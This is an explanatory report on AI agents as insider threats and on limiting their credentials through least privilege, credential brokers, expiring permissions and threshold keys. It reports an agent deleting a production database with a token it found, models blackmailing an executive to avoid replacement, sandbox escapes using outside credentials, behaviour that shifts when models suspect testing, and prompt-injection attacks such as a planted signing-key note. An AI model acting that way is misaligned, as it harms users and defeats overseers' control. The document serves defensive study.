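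None of this took much skill. EDRi reports that every authorized wiretap request passed through Tavaroli's post, so he was supposed to guard a system that he was among the best placed to abuse. Rossi told the senators that the company had also dealt with just over ten leaks of call records by sales and customer service staff in four years. The company used its own records to identify the culprits in all but one case. That case exposed a weakness in how it tracked its system administrators, who had some of the widest access.

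### Twelve cases at the NSA

A more systematic record of insider misuse comes from the NSA, whose analysts can search intercepted communications. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2013) described the 12 cases of intentional misuse that investigators had substantiated since the start of 2003.

At least seven of the 12 people looked up a current or former partner, and none of the recorded motives is ideology, greed or blackmail. One woman suspected an affair after finding a foreign number in her husband's phone. A man searched for six of a former girlfriend's email addresses on his first day with access, and said he had wanted to practice. Another searched a country's telephone numbers to help him learn the language.

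| How the misuse came to light | Cases |
|---|---|
| The person's own admission, or a polygraph test | 5 |
| An audit of searches | 4 |
| A complaint from a woman who suspected that a man was listening to her calls | 1 |
| Not specified | 2 |

An audit caught the man who had searched for his former girlfriend only four days after the search. But the man in the complaint had been listening to women's calls for about five years, and one employee admitted in 2011 to a search he had made in 2004.

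There were probably more than the twelve known cases in that decade, because five of the twelve came out only through an admission or a polygraph.

### Four explanations for the same log entry

Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers deletes the customer database at three in the morning. The log shows a valid credential and a permitted command. Any of four things may have happened:

- An employee told the agent to do it.
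- An outsider hid the instruction in something the agent read.
- The agent mistook the database for a test copy.
- The agent was pursuing a goal that its owner did not want.

### A person gives the order

Misuse by order is closest to what happened at Telecom Italia. The manager there asked a colleague for help, and she could have refused or reported him. An agent can take the place of that colleague.

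Whether an agent refuses depends partly on the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes tests of the model as a coding agent and as an agent that operates a computer, without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds to the released product. Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model compared, but it was also the most willing to help with legitimate security work.

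The person giving an AI agent orders may be an outsider who has taken over the user's machine, as when malicious versions of Nx used developers' own AI tools.

An agent's refusal achieves little if the employee can do the same thing by hand. It matters more when the agent has wider access than the employee, because the employee can then use the agent to do things the company has forbidden them to do.

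### An outsider steers the agent

Comment and Control was an attack of this kind. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (2025) gives a rough idea of how often such attacks succeeded against one product, an agent that works in its user's web browser, where the user is already logged in to email and other accounts. Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, and the attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% of the time with them. In one case, an email claimed that messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation.

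Those results are more than a year old, and models have improved. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 did about as well as or better than its predecessor on every prompt injection test in its system card. But even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker who sends the same email to many agents. If 1% of agents follow the email's instructions, an attacker who sends it to a thousand agents will gain control of about ten.

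Corrupting a human insider usually takes more preparation than steering an AI agent, which an attacker can do without anyone's personal secrets. In 2015 Abelson and colleagues worried that the personnel records stolen from the US Office of Personnel Management would give outsiders leverage over government employees for years.

### The agent makes a mistake

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations. On 24 April 2026 an AI agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database the company's customers relied on in nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published a detailed account the next day, titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

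The agent was doing a routine task in "staging", a separate testing environment, when it found a credential that did not match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It needed a token for this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses for PocketOS's services. He did not know that it could also delete data.

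Crane wrote that there was no way to limit what a Railway token could do. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had access to everything in the account. He conceded that Railway's process for creating tokens had not made the choice obvious. In both versions, a token that Crane had made for managing web addresses could erase his customers' data.

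At first Crane thought he had lost three months of data, because Railway kept its ordinary backups in the volume that the agent had deleted. He spent the Saturday helping rental companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records and calendars. But Railway also kept separate disaster backups. According to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026), Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane.

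When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging, and it quoted a rule against running destructive commands unasked. Crane called this a confession, but the reply is weak evidence of the cause because a language model can write a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not the explanation is true. The agent's actions are better evidence. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, there is no sign that an outsider tricked it, and deleting the database did not help with the task.

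### The agent pursues an unwanted goal

Lynch, Wright and colleagues (2025) tested this possibility for Anthropic in *Agentic Misalignment*, which compares language models to insider threats. They gave 16 models from several developers control of email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the messages that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was having an affair. Its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new plans.

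Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Telling the models not to do such things lowered the rates, but not to zero.

The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and they knew of no such case in real use. The 96% therefore does not estimate how often an office assistant would blackmail its users. But the models could commit blackmail without exceeding their permissions, because they only needed permission to send email. A year later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face also sought something their owner did not want them to have, the answers to a test, and they entered real systems to get it.

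Anthropic's November 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5.2 bears more directly on credentials. Anthropic ran the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate software from other systems. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) also describes a lower tendency to escape.

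This is a big improvement, but the test measures what a model did, regardless of its reason. An agent that uses a credential it happens to find to finish its assigned task, as at PocketOS, counts the same as one with plans of its own. In its report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described unwanted actions it found while monitoring the model, and judged that they were aimed at completing the user's task. It is hard to tell a mistake from an unwanted goal when the agent's only goal is to finish the job by any means.

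### From test rates to ordinary use

Suppose one task in a thousand puts an agent in a situation like those in the sandbox test, and the agent misuses the opportunity 3.1% of the time. A company that runs 10,000 tasks a day can expect 10,000 × 0.001 × 0.031 = 0.31 incidents a day, or about one every three days. At Mythos 5's rate of 39%, it would have almost four a day.

But the one-in-a-thousand figure is invented. If the true figure is one in a million, the same company would wait almost nine years for an incident at the lower rate. A company can use the test to find out whether one model is safer than another under the same conditions, but not to estimate how often those conditions will occur.

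Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. In earlier trials by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was being tested.

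Monitoring real use avoids some of these problems. Anthropic found the unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored for Mythos 5.1. But a completion is a single model response, and one task can require hundreds, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 3.1%. Monitoring can also miss things, as the NSA's audits did.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates both difficulties. Claude models had entered real companies' systems during hacking tests. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It later found a fourth in transcripts it had overlooked. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

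The rate of four in 481 million understates the risk, because most of those transcripts gave the models no opportunity to do the same thing. The first stage of the search flagged possible internet access in only 9.2 million of them.

### How an agent differs from an employee

An employee who misuses access usually has a motive, such as debt, blackmail over an affair, or curiosity about whom a spouse has been calling. Most of the motives on the escrow researchers' list don't apply to an AI agent, which has no debts or personal relationships. But damage can happen without a motive, as it did when PocketOS lost its database even though nobody wanted to destroy it.

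Punishment is much less useful against agents than against people. One member of the military who searched his wife's communications lost rank and half his pay for two months, which may have discouraged others. The NSA cases are a weak example of deterrence, though, since seven of the 12 people retired or resigned before they could be disciplined. An agent has no pay to lose, and although its owner can take away its access, there is little reason to think this would deter other agents. Threatening an agent might make matters worse, since the models in the 2025 experiment resorted to blackmail after learning that they would be replaced.

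Agents are easier to vet than employees. An employer can interview a candidate a few times and check their references, but a developer can test the same model with thousands of simulated chances to misuse access before anyone gives it a credential. The developer can also train the next version to behave better. The advantage shrinks if the model detects the tests, or if a supplier switches a company's agents to a version the company has not tried.

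Agents also work much faster than people. The NSA did well to find an unauthorized search after four days, but that is far too slow when an agent can delete a database in nine seconds. Abdelwahab adds that a person who notices a mistake will stop and ask for help, whereas an agent tends to keep going and may make things worse.

Agents running on the same model share its weaknesses, whereas one analyst's jealousy doesn't spread to the rest of the office. It may not be obvious which agents share a model. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

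It can be harder to establish who was responsible for an agent's action than for an employee's, and most organizations in Baron's survey could not distinguish their agents' actions from people's very clearly. But an agent can leave a transcript of everything it read and did, which is more than investigators usually have for an employee. A company that keeps the transcript can search it for a planted instruction or an order from a user.

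Even a complete transcript won't settle who is to blame. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway for the loss of his database. In a statement that Leib quotes, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, blamed a "rogue customer AI" that had a token with full permissions.

### Does "insider" imply intent?

Cooper's phrase illustrates an objection to calling agents insiders. "Insider" suggests a traitor, and a company looking for treachery may overlook an ordinary token with too much access. The term can also lead people to blame suppliers too little, because a "rogue" agent sounds like something nobody could have prevented.

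This is a good reason to use the word "insider" carefully. But software can check permissions without determining why an agent is making a request. Railway's system received a valid token and a command to delete a volume, and it would have treated a saboteur's command the same way. If the deletion had required a second person's approval, PocketOS would have had some protection in either case.

Courts have treated human insiders similarly. When Vieri sued, Telecom Italia argued that Tavaroli had acted for private reasons unrelated to his job. The Tribunale di Milano rejected this defense. Under Italian law, an employer is liable if the employee's job made the harm possible or merely easier, even if the employee acted deliberately and for purely personal ends. Calling an agent an insider in this sense describes the access its owner has given it, not its motives.

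The cause still matters when the company decides what to do next. It can discipline an employee who gave a malicious order, or replace a token that had too much access. If the agent was pursuing a goal of its own, the company also has to suspect every other agent that runs on the same model.

An agent doesn't have to be malicious to try to get around an obstacle. The PocketOS agent apparently meant to fix a problem in staging. When it lacked the access to do so, it went looking for a token.

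## How can an agent's credentials be narrowed in scope and time?

A company can't rely on an agent to ignore a powerful token like the one at PocketOS, but it can issue tokens with fewer permissions, make them expire sooner and keep the most powerful ones out of the agent's reach. The ideas behind these measures are about fifty years old.

### Least privilege and compartments

According to *Security Design Principles* (2012), in 1974 Jerome Saltzer drew five principles from his work on Multics, an early multi-user computer system. A year later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder extended the list to eight, one of which was least privilege.

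Least privilege limits the damage from accidents as well as attacks. This suits AI agents, because a token without permission to delete a database helps protect it no matter why the agent tries to delete it.

Two more of the principles help put least privilege into practice. A system should refuse access unless somebody has granted it, and it should check every access, not only the first.

Compartmentalization means dividing systems and permissions so that the failure of one part does not expose the others. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an extreme version, complete isolation, in which no information or control passes between compartments. Users isolated this way might as well have separate machines. Letting them share some things but not others is harder.

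"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) uses an airline as an example. A reservation agent can book seats, and a boarding agent can print the passenger list. The airline might not let the reservation agent print it, so that a police request for the list has to go to a manager. Even then, one use for narrow permissions was to make sure the right person handled a government's request for data.

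### One refund, from request to payment

Suppose a customer returns a $40 kettle to an online shop. Dana, in customer support, tells an AI agent to refund order 1847. The shop's payment company accepts an API key that can refund any order the shop has taken. If the agent holds that key, an instruction hidden in a customer's message could lead it to refund thousands of orders.

A more careful shop would handle the request like this:

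1. The agent logs in under its own identity, and the system records that it is working for Dana.
2. Software turns Dana's request into a permission to read order 1847 and refund it once, up to $40, to the card that paid for it.
3. The agent asks a sub-agent, a second agent that does part of the job, to read the customer's messages and confirm the return. The sub-agent can read the messages but can't issue refunds.
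4. The agent proposes the refund, and software outside the language model compares the proposal with the permission.
5. A credential broker, a service that keeps the payment key, carries out the refund and tells the agent the result. The permission then expires.

### Working out what the task needs

The agent needs its own identity so that the shop can see what it did and cancel its access without locking Dana out. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) proposes checking each action against both the agent's own identity and the authority a user has delegated to it. If Dana can't refund more than $200, the agent can't do so for her. If the shop allows the agent to handle only refunds, it can't open payroll records even for a manager who could open them herself.

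OAuth tokens only partly narrow an agent's credentials in scope and time. Ibrahim and Li point out that a token's contents don't change after a service issues it, and that OAuth's designers did not plan for agents that pass work to other agents.

Researchers have tried several ways of turning a request into permissions. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) uses rules that a person writes in advance. In its banking example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment.

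*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write rules for what the agent may do, based on the user's request, and to revise them as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then checks whether each revision allows anything new. It applies narrower rules automatically, but wider ones need approval.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest set of permissions that covers an agent's plan, without using a language model to choose them. It selects from the permission levels that services such as Gmail already define for OAuth, then asks the user to approve the set, much as a phone asks before an app uses the camera. When the researchers had language models choose the permissions instead, commercial models found the smallest set 70–83% of the time, and open-source models only 20–34%.

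The safest time to set an agent's permissions is before it reads anything an attacker could have written. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) describes CapScope, a system for coding agents that does this. A language model uses the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not the files' contents, to predict which permissions the task will need. Other software then fixes the predicted permissions as the upper limit for the whole task.

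### Sub-agents that receive less than their parent

In AgentCap, the system that Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao built, an agent can pass a permission to a sub-agent only under these conditions:

- it covers the same action on the same resource
- it allows no more uses than before
- it expires no later than before
- the sub-agent can pass it on fewer times than its parent could

The last condition stops the chain from growing indefinitely. If the first agent's permission allows three handovers, the next agent's allows at most two, and so on down to none. Each agent signs what it passes on, and a gateway in front of the tools checks every signature back to the original permission.

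Bouras and colleagues give an example of what this can prevent. A developer asks a coding agent to fix failing tests. One sub-agent runs the tests and another edits the code. An attacker has planted a note in the test output saying that a signing key has changed and giving a "new" one to put in a particular file. If the first sub-agent follows the note, the attacker can forge login tokens.

A single set of permissions for the whole task can't stop this attack, because the task requires editing code. CapScope gives that permission only to the sub-agent that makes the edits, so the sub-agent that reads the planted note can't change the file.

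### Checks outside the model

An attacker who can influence the model can also influence any check the model makes on itself, so something outside the model has to check each action. Many agents have no such check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), an audit of common software for building agents, found that the products control which tools an agent can use but do not, by default, authorize each use. An agent with a refund tool could therefore refund any order.

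AgentCap checks the details of each action and where they came from. Suppose a customer's message asks for a refund to go to a different card. If the new card number appears only in the message, AgentCap rejects it, but it would accept the card number in the shop's own order record.

Zhou and Zhang's survey, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), explains that information can influence a decision without having the authority to approve it. A customer's message may be good evidence that a kettle arrived broken, but it can't authorize a payment to a new card.

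Checking one action at a time can miss harm that builds up. Five hundred refunds of $40 might each look proper, but together they cost the shop $20,000. Surapani and colleagues identify how to limit such combined effects as one of the main unsolved problems in authorizing agents.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

The refund agent never needs to see the payment key. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan argues that an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or evades detection.

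*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, puts a small broker beside each agent. The agent sends its request to the broker, which adds the right key and forwards the request. The designers had found credentials scattered through configuration files, some of which any user of the machine could read. With the broker in place, an attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but can't copy the keys.

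This is an improvement, because the attacker loses access as soon as the company regains control of the agent. But a broker that adds the key to every request it receives would still let the attacker refund every order in the meantime. The healthcare design therefore also limits how many requests an agent can send, where they can go and how much data they can carry. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* likewise found that a vault could keep credentials from an agent, but left the approval of individual actions as a remaining risk.

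### What a short life achieves

A credential that expires after its task, like a temporary key under forward secrecy, is useless to someone who finds it in a log file a month later.

A thief who steals a credential at a random point in its lifetime has, on average, half that lifetime left to use it. That is 45 days for a credential that lasts 90 days and 7.5 minutes for one that lasts 15 minutes.

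That helps a lot against a thief who has to work out what the credential opens or who wants to sell it, but much less against an automated attack. The PocketOS agent took nine seconds to delete the database.

Expiry doesn't limit how far back a thief can read with a stolen mailbox token, so the owner still has to limit which messages the token can open.

If a hijacked agent can renew its token, the attacker keeps access after the old one expires. Over eight hours, the attacker can have the agent use 32 fifteen-minute tokens in a row. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared controls in a small test with three malicious actions. A version with only an expiry time and an action limit let eight actions through before it reached the limit. The full system blocked all three malicious actions and completed the legitimate work.

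Renewal therefore has to depend on something the agent doesn't control. In the refund example, the system could stop renewing the permission once the shop's records show the customer has the money. *CreepScope* (2026) studies permissions that stay usable after the need for them has passed, and notes that a system can judge each action correctly and still leave such permissions open.

An approval can also become wrong before it expires. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order is still queued when the market changes and the agent's trading limit falls. Shajari's system gives each set of limits a version number and rejects the order because it was approved under an older version. A queued refund needs a similar check, in case another employee has already paid the customer.

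Taking away an agent's access doesn't erase what it has read. Parkinson and colleagues suggest treating an agent that has read private data as still holding that data until the session ends and the system discards the agent's memory.

### How well the methods work in tests

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, which tests prompt injection in simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. Bouras and colleagues instead tested CapScope on five small code repairs and planted an attack in every run.

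| System and model | Attack success without the system | Attack success with it | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCap, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | Completion of tasks without an attack fell by 7.2 percentage points |
| AgentCap, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | Completion of tasks without an attack fell by 3.1 points |
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change, according to its developers |
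| CapScope, Qwen3.5-Flash | 62.7% | 4.0% | Completed repairs fell from 96.0% to 90.7% |

These are large reductions, and they don't depend on the model detecting an attack. In the CapScope tests, the model tried to carry out the planted instruction in 34 of 75 runs, but the attack succeeded in only three.

All three attacks came through an agent instruction file that the coordinating agent normally reads. Bouras and colleagues explain that planted text can influence which permissions the coordinator gives its sub-agents. The sub-agents can never exceed the limit for the whole task, but within that limit their safety depends on the coordinator.

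The zero in the first row calls for some caution because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote the rules themselves, using the benchmark's descriptions of its tools and tasks, and ran each test once. A company would have to write equally good rules for its own business. The paper also leaves for future work how AgentCap would fare against attackers who adapt to it.

Progent's result is impressive because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who approved every request for wider permissions, so the approval step gave no protection. When a person reviewed the requests properly, the attack success rate fell to zero. *Progent* also reports a drop from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text may still lead Progent to relax its rules, and that its guarantees depend on how good the rules are.

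None of these tests measures false denials, the legitimate actions that a system wrongly blocks, in a way that allows a direct comparison. Task completion rates provide some indirect evidence. When Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran Progent on their version of AgentDojo without an attack, it completed 68.0% of the tasks, compared with 78.4% for AgentCap and about 81% for an unprotected agent. Progent often blocked legitimate actions because their details differed from what its language model had predicted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao developed AgentCap, so an independent group should repeat the comparison.

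CapScope failed to complete seven of its 75 repairs. In two, it had not given any agent permission to make the necessary edit. In two others, the sub-agent that ran the tests worked out the right edit but lacked permission to make it, and no agent passed the work to the sub-agent that could. The last three repairs were correct but ran out of time. CapScope also more than doubled the average time per run, from 145 to 316 seconds, partly because the model kept retrying actions that the system had blocked.

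### The case for wider access

An agent that sees too little can make bad decisions. The refund agent can see order 1847, but it can't see that the same customer has claimed refunds on nine other orders this month. An experienced employee would probably notice. If the shop tightens the agent's permissions to prevent theft by outsiders, it may make fraud by customers easier.

Saltzer and Schroeder described a way around this, which they called a protected subsystem. Only certain programs can open the data, and users can ask those programs a fixed set of questions. For example, a user might learn the average of the figures in a file without seeing any of them. The shop could give its agent a tool that reports whether a customer's refund history looks unusual. This works well for questions that somebody anticipated.

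It is also hard to predict what access many tasks will need. Shi and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to do whatever Alice's email says. The agent learns that it must post a summary on Slack, a workplace messaging service, only after it opens the email. The legitimate request for more access arrives in an email, where an attacker would also put a malicious one.

There may be no single smallest set of permissions. An agent could find a delivery address in either the customer database or the shipping department's mailbox, and neither permission includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a cost formula to choose between such options but does not discuss whether the formula's answer is the only best one. The shop would have to decide whether it would rather expose the database or the mailbox.

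The usual answer to uncertainty is to start with little access and ask for more, but people get tired of being asked. In three months of simulated Gmail use, MiniScope had to ask for confirmation between 18% and 60% of the time, depending on the type of user. Parkinson and colleagues cite one company's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. This suggests that asking users will stop few actions, though it doesn't prove they were careless, since some of the requests were surely reasonable.

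Agents don't reliably choose the narrower option by themselves. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios, in which six of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with a small amount of access and draws on a limited budget to get more. The extra access expires, and the agent can see how much of the budget each option would use. Requests use more of the budget as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out.

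The system multiplies the price by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has, or would have after the request. The multiplier is 1.5 with one of the three elements and 3 with two, and the system always refuses the third.

The proposed rule is appealing but untested, and it could rule out useful work. It treats any power to change things outside the agent like a power to send information out, so an agent that had read a customer's message and private records could not issue a refund in the same session. The shop would need a person or a separate program to issue it, which may be sensible for a $4,000 refund but seems excessive for a refund on a kettle.

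### What official bodies recommend

Least privilege is the first of ten principles for managing agents in a consensus on AI safety that followed a conference in Singapore in May 2026. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries took part, including AI companies and government institutes. They recommend basing an agent's permissions on its current task, adjusting them as the task changes and requiring explicit authorization for anything more. They also recommend giving each agent a unique identity and credentials that expire and that it can't transfer.

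The consensus is that an agent's developers should build in checks before each use of a tool, the company using the agent should decide which actions need fresh approval, and cloud providers should supply isolated places to run it. Dividing the work this way is sensible, since a developer can't know which of a customer's databases matters most. But each party could assume that another has dealt with the problem.

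NIST has been more tentative. It began an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026, and its cybersecurity center says organizations can't get the full benefits of agents without understanding how identification, authentication and authorization apply to agents. NIST's work with an outside consortium suggests setting different levels of trust for different uses. China's industry ministry has gone further and advised organizations not to let agents use administrator privileges at all.

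Least privilege for agents is still mostly advice rather than law, and practice lags behind the advice. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that organizations are adopting agents faster than they are adapting their identity and permission systems. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of research, found no standard practice for protecting agents' credentials.

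### Is the broker a new escrow agent?

A broker that serves a whole company has much in common with an escrow agent, as does a secret store. An identity provider, which establishes who each AI agent is, can be just as dangerous if someone steals its signing key, as happened at Microsoft.

The test results don't cover this risk. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao assume that nobody has broken into AgentCap or stolen its keys, and Parkinson and colleagues explicitly leave out a compromised identity provider. These assumptions are reasonable for a study of prompt injection, but they mean the 0% in the table applies to a hijacked agent, not to a thief who has the key that signs the permissions.

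A broker is easier to defend than an escrow center because the company can inspect it and replace most of its credentials after a theft. For many companies, the realistic alternative is to keep copies of the same keys in dozens of configuration files, which is worse.

The company can reduce the remaining risk by running several brokers. Suppose ten brokers each hold the credentials for five systems, and each has a 1% chance per year of a break-in. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, compared with 1% for a single broker that holds all fifty. The expected loss is the same, half a system a year, but a typical break-in exposes five systems instead of fifty. This advantage disappears if one flaw in the software lets a thief into all ten.

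The broker's own credentials should also be narrow. If the payment company offers a key that can only send refunds to the original card, the shop should give the broker that key. A thief who stole it could still refund thousands of orders, but couldn't send the money to a new account.

Ganesan proposes a design that relies less on a central store. Each agent has a separate key for each service, held in hardware that makes it hard to copy, and a person signs a mandate limiting what the agent may do. Zhou and Zhang describe a related system in which the user approves an exact description of one operation, and the service holding the credentials carries out only that operation.

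In the refund example, Dana would sign an approval to refund $40 on order 1847. This would protect the shop from a thief who has broken into the broker only if the payment company checks her signature itself. If the broker alone checks it, the thief can take the payment key and skip the check.

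## Can dangerous authority be split, recorded and withdrawn?

A company needs a few very powerful keys, however narrow its agents' permissions are, because someone has to be able to appoint administrators, sign login tokens and restore everything after a disaster. The company can prevent any person or agent from using such a key alone, record each use, and make sure it can withdraw the access.

### Splitting a key into shares

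A company that keeps only one copy of a key can lose it in a fire, but each extra copy gives a thief another place to steal it from. Adi Shamir's 1979 paper *How to Share a Secret* showed how to avoid both problems. Secret sharing splits a secret into n shares so that any k of them restore it and fewer than k reveal nothing.

Suppose the secret is 7, and any two of three people should be able to restore it. The company picks a random number, say 3, and uses it as the slope of a line:

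f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

"Modulo 11" means dividing by 11 and keeping the remainder. The value at x = 1 is 10, which stays 10. At x = 2 it is 13, which becomes 2, and at x = 3 it is 16, which becomes 5. The three people therefore get the shares (1, 10), (2, 2) and (3, 5).

Two points determine a line. The holders of the first two shares subtract 10 from 2 to get the slope, −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from the value at x = 1 to get the value at x = 0, which is 10 − 3 = 7. The other two pairs of shares also give 7.

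One share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because exactly one line runs from the point (1, 10) to each possible secret from 0 to 10, and all eleven are equally likely. A scheme that needs three shares uses a curve with an x² term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve.

The company can also change the shares without changing the secret. If it picks a new slope, 5, the shares become (1, 1), (2, 6) and (3, 0). A thief who stole (1, 10) last year and steals (2, 6) today will calculate the secret as 3 instead of 7. Shamir recommended changing the shares often for this reason, though it works only if the holders destroy the old ones.

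### Signing without rebuilding the key

Shamir's example is a company that signs its checks digitally. Each executive carries a card with one share of the signature key. A machine accepts any three cards, rebuilds the key, signs the check and destroys the key. A dishonest executive needs two accomplices to forge a check. But the whole key exists inside the machine for a moment, so someone who has tampered with the machine could copy the key and sign checks alone from then on.

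In threshold signing, each holder does part of the calculation with their own share of the key, and the holders combine the results instead of the shares. As NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* explains, the key stays split even while they are using it.

The toy example shows why this is possible. Suppose that "signing" meant multiplying the secret, 7, by 4. Working modulo 11, the first holder multiplies 10 by 4 and gets 7, and the second multiplies 2 by 4 and gets 8. The line through (1, 7) and (2, 8) reaches 6 at x = 0, which is the same as 7 × 4. The holders have produced the signature without reconstructing the secret. Anyone could divide by 4 here to recover the shares, so real schemes use calculations that nobody can practically reverse.

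Threshold signing is still becoming routine. In January, NIST (2026) invited researchers to submit schemes as reference material. It scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October.

The method would suit a key that signs login tokens, like the one Storm-0558 stole from Microsoft. It does much less for an ordinary API key, because the service expects to receive the whole key with each request. For such a key, the company has to split the decision instead, by making the credential broker wait for several approvals. This protects against one careless or dishonest approver, but not against a thief who has taken over the broker.

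### What five holders gain

Suppose five people each hold a share, a thief needs three, and each holder has a 5% chance per year of losing their share to a thief. If these losses are independent, the chance that three or more holders fall is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

The first term covers exactly three losses, which can happen in ten ways, and the other two cover four and five losses. Splitting the key cuts the risk from 5% to about 0.12%.

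If there is also a 2% chance that one event defeats all five, perhaps because they all use the same password manager, the risk becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 0.021, which is 18 times as high.

| Who can use the key | Risk with independent losses only | Risk with a 2% common cause as well |
|---|---|---|
| One holder alone | 5% | 6.9% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 2.1% |
| All five together | 0.00003% | 2.0% |

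Splitting the key is still worthwhile, but almost all the remaining risk comes from the common cause. Requiring more shares doesn't reduce that risk, and it makes the key harder to use. If each holder is reachable 90% of the time, the company can gather three of the five holders about 99% of the time, but all five only about 59% of the time.

### AI approvers that make the same mistakes

A company might use several AI models to approve its agents' actions. If they are copies of one model reading the same poisoned document, the chance that they all wrongly approve an action is almost as high as the chance that one does. Using different models helps less than one might expect.

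Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one statement follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. Had their errors been independent, that should have happened less than once. Kohli converts this into an effective number of independent judges:

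effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the answer is about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, and they still shared errors when they differed in model family, prompt style and training. Neither study tested the approval of agents' actions, and people disagreed about many of Kohli's questions, so the studies' figures shouldn't be used in the five-holder calculation. But they are a good reason not to assume that five AI approvers are independent.

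Changing what an approver reads may help more than changing the model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a second model that approves or blocks the riskier actions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The approver receives the user's messages and the proposed command, but not the files the agent has read or the agent's own explanations. If instructions in a poisoned file lead the agent to propose sending passwords to a website, the approver receives that command without the file's text and can see that the user never mentioned the website.

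This also deprives the approver of useful information, such as whether the agent looked up or guessed the number of the job it is about to cancel. In a test on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, the approver let 17% through. In most of the failures that Anthropic examined, the approver had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

### Approving access for someone else

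Parisel looks for two dangerous patterns among agents that can approve access they don't have themselves. In one, the approver can influence the agent that receives the access, so the approver can in effect use it too. In the other, the requesting agent can influence the approver. In Parisel's example, one agent writes to a review queue that a second agent reads before deciding whether to release something to the first, so the first agent supplies the evidence for its own request.

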